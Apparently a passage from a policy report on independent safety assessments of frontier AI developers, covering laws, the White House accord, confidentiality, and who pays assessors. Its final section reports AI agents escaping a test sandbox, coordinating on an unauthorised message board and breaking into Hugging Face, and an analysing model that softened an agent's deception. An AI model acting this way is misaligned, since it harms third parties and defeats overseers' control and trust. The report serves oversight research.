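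| Illinois SB 315 | The developer retains its own auditor | Independent third party | Annual audit of large developers | 1 January 2028 | Could ask for the audit, plus a supplement for the run |
| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided | Undecided | A study by the legislature's commission | Report due 1 November 2026 | None yet |
| Federal draft | CAISI | Independent of the AI industry | Licensed IVO for large developers, with reports every six months | Within a year, if Congress passes it | Could accept proof of a licensed IVO, but reports are not public |

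### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 will produce auditors sooner than any of these laws will. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor the risks of its models, establish internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators check whether the controls work, and let an independent board committee oversee the results.

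The accord gave no dates. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep this promise by signing a contract on the last day and receiving the first report a year later.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and it is unclear whether they declined or had some other reason. Google is therefore the only one of the three largest cloud providers that has promised to let an outside auditor examine its own AI safety controls.

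Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An AI company could hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work.

Desai has a commercial interest in how this question is settled, since a rule that favoured accredited firms would bring customers to Schellman. Such a rule could also exclude non-profit evaluators that know more about models. Desai's criticism is still correct, because the accord lets the company under examination choose its auditor. But the remedy should be a test that both kinds of organisation can pass, rather than a rule that assessors must hold the accreditations audit firms already have.

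The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it makes the accord binding, the most useful addition would be a definition of a qualified assessor.

### Accreditation before 2028

A compute provider that wanted certificates in 2027 couldn't wait for California. The quickest solution would be for an existing accreditation body, such as A2LA, to approve joint teams provisionally. It would check the audit firm and the evaluator separately, test the whole team on a model with planted flaws, and watch its first real assessment. SB 813 requires California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, so some of this work might count towards a later IVO designation.

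The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a clearinghouse with a role in accreditation. A single such body could spare assessors from proving their skill separately in California, Illinois and Virginia. It could also keep the planted flaws secret, record which ones each assessor had missed, and check for conflicts of interest across the industry. But a mistake by a single accreditor would affect every certificate, and the clearinghouse would need money and leaders from outside the companies its assessors examine.

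OpenAI would also prefer a national system. CIO Dive reported that when Newsom signed the two California laws, the company called them a step in the right direction but wrote that it wanted independent technical assessments to be a federal requirement. A large developer benefits from one set of rules, whether or not they are strict.

Even good assessors need a standard to audit against. Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and described California's laws as a first step. SB 813 and AB 1405 mostly deal with the assessor, so a compute scheme would still have to supply the standard, along with the ways to report failures and get them fixed that Bogen has called for.

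### How many organisations could do the work

Probably no organisation could carry out a full AAL-2 assessment alone at the end of 2026. METR comes closest, since it has examined internal models at four developers, but it is not a professional audit firm. Schellman and its competitors are professional audit firms, but they lack METR's experience of examining internal models.

Joint teams are a more realistic measure, and their number depends on whichever skill is scarcer:

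joint teams = the smaller of (technical teams, audit teams)

A few dozen firms are qualified to assess cloud services for FedRAMP, so there could easily be 30 audit teams. Far fewer organisations have the technical skills. METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Transluce all study advanced models. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and Irregular in hacking and the security of AI systems. There are others, but several organisations would have to combine to cover every subject in a compute certificate, and all of them have other work. A reasonable guess is that they could form three or four complete technical teams, which would limit the number of joint teams to three or four as well.

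That is just enough for six developers with four large runs a year, if the teams did nothing else. But the White House accord and the Illinois audits will also need the same people. Conflicts of interest will leave even fewer evaluators to choose from, because an evaluator that helped a developer design its tests shouldn't then certify them.

The supply can grow, but slowly. If each team of eight trained four new specialists a year and nobody left, three teams would become 3 × 1.5² = 6.75, or almost seven, after two years. If each team also lost two specialists a year, annual growth would fall to 25% and there would be fewer than five teams. Many of those who left would probably go to AI developers, which need the same skills and can usually pay more.

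## Assessing a developer without passing its secrets to the provider

An assessor who spends months at a developer, reading its logs and repeating its tests, also learns how it trains its models. Some compute providers would like to know this. Google, for example, sells chips to Anthropic and competes with it. A developer will probably let an assessor in only if it trusts that what the assessor learns won't reach the provider.

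### What the provider already knows

A provider gets some of a developer's secrets just by selling it compute.

| What the developer wants to hide | Why a competitor would want it | What the provider already learns |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | To copy them in its own next model | Little, though the traffic between chips may hint at how the developer divides the work |
| Training data | To buy or collect the same data | How much data the developer stores and moves, but not what it contains |
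| Planned capabilities | To change its own plans in response | Almost nothing beyond what the size of the order suggests |
| Size and timing of a run | To release its own model first | Nearly everything about the chips it rents out, but nothing about chips from other providers |
| Known weaknesses | To exploit them, or mention them to customers | Faults in the rented systems, but not failed safety tests |

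The provider therefore learns almost nothing new from a certificate that gives the size and dates of a run on its own chips. It learns more if the developer splits the run between those chips and others. For example, a provider that supplies 60,000 chips and sees a certificate for 100,000 learns that its customer has found another 40,000.

Information about the developer's security weaknesses needs the most care because an assessment uncovers new ones. If the assessor finds a way to copy the weights without leaving a trace, its notes on the method are more useful to a thief than most of the developer's own documents.

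### From the confidentiality agreement to the tests

Suppose Example Labs, the fictional developer with a run planned for September 2027, goes through an eight-step assessment in which the provider takes no part.

| Step | What leaves the developer | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | The fact that an assessment will take place | Assessor and certifier |
| Scoping | The run's size and dates, and a list of the tests | Assessor |
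| Document review on the premises | The assessor's notes, but no copies | Assessor |
| Staff interviews | Notes without names | Assessor |
| Technical tests | Scores and a description of the method; weights and raw outputs stay behind | Assessor |
| Draft findings | Nothing new, since the draft goes to the developer | Assessor and developer |
| Dispute | The disputed passage; the certifier's staff read the evidence on the premises | Assessor, developer and certifier |
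| Report | The full report, and a short record for the provider | Certifier holds the report; provider gets only the record |

The confidentiality agreement should also settle what the assessor may publish, because a developer is likely to accept fairer terms before anyone has found a problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

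The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared about two weeks later. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted parts. A certifier also needs a guarantee that no confidentiality term can stop the assessor from telling it about a failure.

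The scope of an assessment determines what the assessor will see. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments, which describes its member companies' practices, ties access to the purpose of the work. An assessor who wants to confirm the developer's results may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. An assessor who wants to test whether the conclusions hold under a different method needs more time with the model, and perhaps a version with little safety training.

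The Forum also counts designing tests for the developer's internal use as third-party assessment when outside experts do it. A compute scheme should treat this work as advice instead, because the same experts would later have to judge their own tests.

According to the Forum, assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary" and should first show that they can protect it. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide what is necessary, and the Forum's members are developers, who have an interest in a low minimum. The report accepts, for instance, that repeating a test may be infeasible if the technique would reveal a company's intellectual property, which could prevent assessors from repeating a developer's most important tests. In a compute scheme, the scheme owner should set the minimum access for each assurance level, and a developer that offers less should get a lower level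 or no certificate.

OpenAI negotiated the scope of its current pilot itself. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached the same conclusion, though he welcomed the choice of evaluators.

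The evaluators still get extensive access, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week stay to review the company's own alignment tests.

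Limiting an assessment to one question protects secrets, and six people studying that question may learn more about it than an employee who can open every file. But they could miss a problem just outside it, so a certificate would have to cover only that question. Apollo Research is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considers essential.

During document review and testing, the evidence should stay on the developer's computers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment, which serves this purpose. Sending a model outside the company is riskier. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models online.

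### What employees may tell an assessor

Interviews are harder to control than documents because an engineer who explains why a test failed may also explain how the model works. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research deals with this by restricting publication. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

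This rule prevents a careless or mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it also gives the company a say over testimony about itself. In a compute scheme, the assessor should be free to follow up any remark. If an engineer mentions that managers skipped a test in May, the assessor can ask for that month's records and base the finding on them.

Employees also need to know that they can speak to the assessor without losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026, and the two sides give different reasons. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns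 or speaking out, and gave no further details.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

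Public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right. Under either account, before the first interview, the developer should sign a list of the subjects its staff may discuss with the assessor and promise not to punish anyone who stays within it. Such a list would have made the limits harder to overstep if OpenAI's account is correct, and given the researchers some protection if theirs is.

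The three also feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement at the company. An assessor would struggle to detect this, since a frightened engineer and one with nothing to report may give the same short answers. Interviewing people privately and leaving names out of the notes help a little, but managers can often guess the source when only two people ran the test being discussed.

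### Draft findings and the published report

The developer should see a draft of the report because the assessor may have misunderstood something or included a secret by accident. The developer may also need time to fix a security hole before others read about it. OpenAI has asked for this time in its principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The final report should still record what was wrong and when the developer fixed it. Otherwise a developer could neglect its security all year and fix it only when the assessor arrives.

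In its pilot with four developers in early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each company and could disclose non-public information only if that company approved it. A week before publishing the joint report, METR sent all four a draft and made minor edits after their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report. A certifier could give a developer similar rights to correct facts and protect secrets, and leave disputes over conclusions to people who took no part in the assessment.

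METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much evidence a published report can leave out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

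METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR had seen this evidence and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

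Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor would gain a lot from knowing how the company had doubled its pace. An assessor can judge redactions for readers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

The November redactions still make the conclusion hard to check. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could simply verify.

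Cotra's argument applies to a compute scheme too, even though the provider doesn't need the evidence to release the chips. If only the assessor sees the evidence, nobody else can tell a careful assessment from a careless one. The accreditation body should therefore be able to read the full file on the developer's premises. The scheme owner could also require the developer to publish the evidence after, say, two years, when most of it would no longer help a competitor.

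### The minimum record for the provider

The provider needs five pieces of information to match a certificate to an order for chips.

| Field | Entry for Example Labs | What the provider does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Example Labs | Compares it with the customer on the contract |
| Scope | Run B, using up to 60,000 of this provider's chips for 90 days | Compares it with the order and later with the bills |
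| Assurance level | AAL-2 for security and procedures; AAL-1 for dangerous-ability tests | Checks that it meets the compute condition |
| Dates | Issued 20 August 2027; expires at the end of the run or on 31 December 2027 | Checks that the certificate covers the run |
| Status | Valid | Checks it again on the day it releases the chips |

The certifier would sign the record digitally so that nobody could forge it. If a run were split, the certifier would keep the total size to itself and check that the parts add up to that total.

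This record is much shorter than the scope statement suggested earlier for Example Labs, which mentions a second data centre and a promise to test the model after one-fifth of its training. Example Labs might be willing to show that statement to CoreWeave, which has no competing model, but not to Google. The certifier could keep the statement and apply the scheme's rules on unacceptable omissions itself. The provider would then be unable to catch an omission that the certifier had wrongly accepted, which is another reason for the accreditation body to read some of the files.

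A public register should contain even less. If it listed individual runs, competitors would know when Example Labs planned to start training its next model. The register could show only the company certificate and its status, and the provider could use a code from the developer to look up the run.

### What a refusal or delay reveals

Even five fields can give something away, especially when one of them is missing. Suppose that 5% of developers applying for a certificate have a serious flaw, that 80% of those receive their certificates late or not at all, and that 20% of the others are late for harmless reasons. When a certificate is late, the chance that the developer has a serious flaw is

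(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17%

The delay has more than tripled the provider's suspicion. The same delay from a more punctual certifier would raise it further. If only 5% of sound developers were certified late, the provider's suspicion would rise to about 46%, because a delay would rarely have a harmless explanation.

METR (2026) warns its staff about a similar leak. Its confidentiality policy lists "confirming we don't have access to something" as an easy mistake to make, because doing so also reveals information.

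The certifier could keep the application date secret, so that a provider wouldn't know a certificate was late until the chips were due. It could also limit the status field to two values, "valid" and "not valid", so that the provider couldn't tell a refusal from a late application or no application at all.

Neither measure hides everything from the provider. If Example Labs has ordered chips for 1 September and has no certificate that morning, the provider knows something has gone wrong. A certificate that becomes invalid halfway through a run reveals even more. The provider needs to know about it to enforce the compute condition, so a developer that wants the chips has to accept this much exposure.

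### What confidential computing could prove

Confidential computing could reduce the number of people who need to see a secret at all. It would let a developer prove a fact about a model or a training run without handing over the evidence, in four steps:

1. The chip sets aside a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment. It encrypts data that leaves this area, so the provider's administrators can't read it.
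2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program in the protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed measurement changes completely if anyone alters a single line of the program.
3. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program everyone agreed to run.
4. The developer then sends in its encrypted data. The program does its work and releases only the agreed result.

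Example Labs and its assessor could, for instance, agree on a program that gives the model 500 questions about biological weapons and counts the usable answers. Example Labs would never see the questions, and the assessor would never hold the weights. If the model gave three usable answers, the program would release the figure 0.6%, below Example Labs' own limit of 1%. The provider could receive even less, such as a signed message that the model had passed the test one-fifth of the way through its training.

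The proof covers only what happened inside the protected area. It can show that a particular program ran on a particular set of weights, but not whether the 500 questions were any good, whether the developer has a second model on someone else's chips, or whether a manager has the authority to stop the run.

The technology is partly ready. Nvidia's H100 chips have a confidential mode, and Anthropic has published a white paper with the AI security company Irregular on running finished models this way. Irregular explains that the model works on unencrypted data inside the protected area but can't be seen from outside, and considers the method a promising part of a system for protecting weights. Training is harder because tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange data, and every connection between them needs protection. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have used confidential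 computing to prove anything to a provider about a frontier training run.

Confidential computing is weakest against the compute provider, the company from which the developer most wants to hide its secrets, because the provider has physical access to the server. In October 2025, university researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which requires such access and uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered the keys that some Intel processors use to sign their measurements, and anyone with such a key can sign a false measurement. For now, confidential computing can therefore support an assessor's visit but not replace it.

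### One assessor with several rivals' secrets

If three qualified teams serve six developers, an assessor will hold the secrets of several competitors, and one break-in could expose them all. An assessor could also leak a secret accidentally. If it asks whether Google has tried a certain way of making training more stable, Google may guess that Anthropic has.

A certifier can protect a developer's secrets by keeping its own teams apart. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's answers. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, practises awkward questions with new staff, and keeps a log of slips. Its policy also covers meeting names, because screens outside the meeting rooms display them.

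Complete separation, with a different team for each developer, would be expensive. Under the earlier estimates, each developer needs only 21 team-weeks a year, so the six teams would each be idle for more than half the year, and the scheme would need 48 specialists instead of 24. Even then, the people who review every team's findings would learn something about all six developers.

A scheme could also ban assessors from moving straight to a developer. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include cool-off periods. A 12-month wait would make many secrets out of date. However, California, where several of the largest developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from changing jobs. An assessor could instead keep departing staff on its payroll for some months, away from confidential work, but that is expensive and doesn't stop them from using what they still remember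 afterwards. Bans would also make the work less attractive to specialists who are already scarce.

Security requirements are the third reply, and METR's experience shows why they matter. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In March, a researcher put an AI-written application on the internet with a flaw that switched off its login. An attacker stole a key for public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because it was accustomed to heavy use and error messages, and partly because the credits were free and the key had no spending limit.

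In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for a way in. At about the same time, a bug in one of those systems made unpublished test data accessible, including data from sensitive models, which METR had stored there by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers took no sensitive data in either incident. Its most sensitive information, such as training methods and release dates, was kept behind separate barriers. METR has since hired a head of security and isolated its public systems.

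METR held a SOC 2 Type I certificate in February, but that kind of report couldn't have shown that METR's safeguards would work in March and May. A compute scheme should require assessors to provide a Type II report and to have outsiders try to break into their systems.

It is safer for the assessor to keep less of the developer's information. Example Labs could keep the complete evidence file on its own premises, while the certifier kept only a digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if Example Labs later changed a page. Someone who stole the assessor's records would get its notes and scores but not the documents behind them. The notes on unrepaired weaknesses would still be useful to a thief, so the assessor should add those to the file at Example Labs and delete its own copy as soon as the certifier has made its decision.

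## Paying assessors and keeping them independent

Under FedRAMP and most other certification schemes, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor, so a strict assessor may lose the client to a more lenient one. An assessor that keeps a developer's secrets may therefore still write a dishonest report.

That risk would be unusually large in a compute scheme. If three teams serve six developers, each team gets about half its income from one client. Suppose a strict finding would cost an assessor $5 million in future fees. Suppose also that getting caught in a false one would cost it $20 million, because it would lose its accreditation and perhaps a lawsuit. An assessor that cared only about money would write the false finding whenever the chance of getting caught was below

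5 ÷ 20 = 25%

A scheme can reduce the $5 million by not letting the developer choose its assessor. It can also repeat some of the assessor's checks, which makes the assessor more likely to get caught. An experiment in India tried both at once. The best historical evidence on who should pay assessors comes from the bond market.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, only Moody's took money from the companies it rated.

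*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating, as one would expect if the fees caused the change.

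Some of the higher ratings may instead have reflected better information, because a company may tell an agency more when the two have a contract. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. A compute scheme can get this information without the conflict of interest by requiring the developer to give access to an assessor it didn't choose.

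Issuers also choose agencies that are likely to favour them. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* finds that new bonds are more likely to have ratings from agencies with a positive bias towards the issuer, and that issuers often delay a less favourable rating until after they have sold the bond. The effect is strongest for complex bonds, which are harder to rate, and a frontier developer is at least as hard to judge. Bond investors protect themselves by demanding higher interest, but a compute provider cannot make a similar adjustment and loses little if the certificate is wrong.

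### When the relying party pays

Making the provider pay would remove the developer's hold over the assessor, but the provider has interests of its own. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment on a similar problem, in which graduate students played rating analysts. Students who learned that an important client would profit if the rated company did well gave higher ratings than those who learned that the client would profit if the company did badly.

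A compute provider can both compete with an AI developer and own part of it, as Google does with Anthropic. An assessor paid by Google might not know which result would please Google.

The bias in the experiment was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors, who might notice an inaccurate rating. If only the certifier saw the full report, a compute scheme would have few readers who might notice an inaccurate assessment.

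Credit rating agencies can have a conflict of interest even when investors pay them. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency whose income comes from investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so these investors benefit when a high-yield bond gets a good grade. A provider that can't sell chips without a certificate would have much the same reason to want one.

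Evidence from factory audits is more encouraging about payment by the relying party. Clothing brands and other buyers often require their suppliers to pass audits of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, all by an auditing firm that worked in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the same factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

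The researchers didn't assign payers at random, so the factories that paid for their own audits may have been better run. Even if the payer did cause the difference, the result may not apply to compute providers, because their incentives differ from those of a buyer protecting its reputation from a scandal at its supplier. Short and colleagues describe a 2012 fire at a factory in Pakistan that killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits, weeks after auditors had certified the factory's working conditions. Compute providers might also suffer from a customer's disaster, but they earn money from the customer in the meantime, whereas a clothing brand can usually buy its shirts elsewhere.

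### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Before the experiment, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

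Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for the new arrangement and left the rest with the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
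- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

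Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new arrangement, this fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new arrangement than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

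This pattern probably arose because honest reports changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was above the limit by a factor of less than one and a half.

### Which reform deserves the credit

The experiment can't show how much of the 80% drop in false reports came from random assignment, central payment or any other single change, because every plant in the new arrangement got all the reforms.

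The evidence about the individual parts of the arrangement is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend, when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise when the bonuses started. Tentative evidence also suggests that, after a repeat check on one of their clients, auditors became more accurate at plants outside the new arrangement.

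Duflo and colleagues could rule out the explanation that the new arrangement simply attracted more honest audit firms, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives made a large difference to how the same firms reported, although other researchers had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

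The parts also seem to depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. With repeat checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would choose whom to hire the next year. And an assigned auditor can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests.

### Five ways to pay

Choosing the assessor and paying it are separate powers, so a compute scheme could combine some of these arrangements.

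| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Likely bias | Main difficulty with six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Developer | Towards a pass | One client may provide half of an assessor's income |
| Provider pays | Provider | Towards a pass if it wants the sale; towards a refusal if it competes | Developers often rent from several providers, which would have to share the bill |
| Pooled fund | Whoever runs the fund | Towards the fund's managers | Six large contributors could control it |
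| Random assignment | Scheme owner, by lot | Little from the developer | Few assessors are free of conflicts, and somebody still has to pay |
| Public funding | Government agency | Towards the government's wishes | A budget cut could stop every assessment |

The developer-pays model can be improved. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings up front, so an issuer couldn't withhold the fee after a bad result. A compute scheme could include the same rule, but the developer could still hire a different assessor the next year.

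Public money removes that threat. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. An assessor that depends on an annual appropriation might hesitate to fail a company the administration likes, or to pass one it is in a dispute with.

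The best arrangement is probably for a pooled fund to pay assessors and for the scheme owner to assign them. The federation's proposal is similar: companies would opt in to paying fees, and the clearinghouse would match auditors with audits. Its weakness is that a developer with something to hide could choose not to opt in. If compute providers made participation a condition of access, developers that stayed out would find it harder to get compute.

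Providers could collect the money as a small charge on each chip-hour. Suppose each company assessment costs $1 million, each of the 24 run supplements costs $150,000, and repeat checks add 20%:

(6 × $1 million + 24 × $150,000) × 1.2 = $11.52 million

If every run uses 60,000 chips for 90 days, the 24 runs take about 3.1 billion chip-hours. The charge would be about 0.4 cents per chip-hour, or 0.2% of an assumed price of $2. It should be based on the previous year's use, so refusing a certificate wouldn't immediately reduce the fund's income. Developers that train on their own chips would have to contribute too.

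### A market with six clients

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and a compute scheme would differ from Gujarat's in several ways. An audit team there could take up to 15 plants a year, so a team with a full load would lose about 7% of its work if one client left. A team with only two developers as clients would lose half. Taking away the client's choice of assessor therefore matters more in AI than it did in Gujarat.

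Random assignment would be harder to arrange. If one of three assessors has a conflict of interest and another has just finished its term with the developer, only one is left to draw, and the developer would know the result in advance. The developer still couldn't dismiss its assessor, so this matters less than it seems.

It would be better for the scheme owner to repeat one-fifth of the checks within every company assessment than to repeat one in five assessments in full. If it repeated full assessments, a team that does two a year would have a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance that neither was repeated. If it repeated one-fifth of the checks in each, an assessor that falsified five findings would have a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of getting caught, well above the 25% at which cheating stops being profitable. One false finding would carry only a 20% risk, so the scheme owner should repeat the most important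 checks more often.

In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the repeat checks, and they did not compete for business from the plants they checked. In AI, the people with the right skills mostly work for other assessors, who might exaggerate a rival's mistakes or quietly agree to overlook each other's. University laboratories or CAISI, the federal centre that already tests models, would be better placed to do the repeat checks.

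Accuracy bonuses would suit checks of access logs and repeated tests better than expert judgments. Two biologists may disagree about whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, while two chemists measuring the same wastewater can expect similar numbers. To check judgments, a scheme could plant a known flaw, such as a risky exception in a safety procedure, and see whether the assessor reports it. Only one or two people at the developer should know about the flaw, or someone will warn the assessor.

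One advantage of a small market is that everyone would soon hear about a bad assessment. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but they add that without regulatory oversight, even very concentrated markets in the United States haven't kept report quality reliably high.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

AI evaluators already depend on developers in ways that don't involve payment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had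 joined the attack.

METR took no payment, as is its standard policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed them to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Gifts of credits aren't unusual. METR (2026) disclosed that a model developer had also donated the roughly $600,000 in credits that an attacker used up that spring.

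METR disclosed the terms. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, which left out earlier incidents in training and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes.

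METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms of its work. It also stated that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It said it stood by its conclusions, but that "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction had been affected by its worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

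The credits created another problem because METR used them on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR found no instance of Sol lying but couldn't rule it out.

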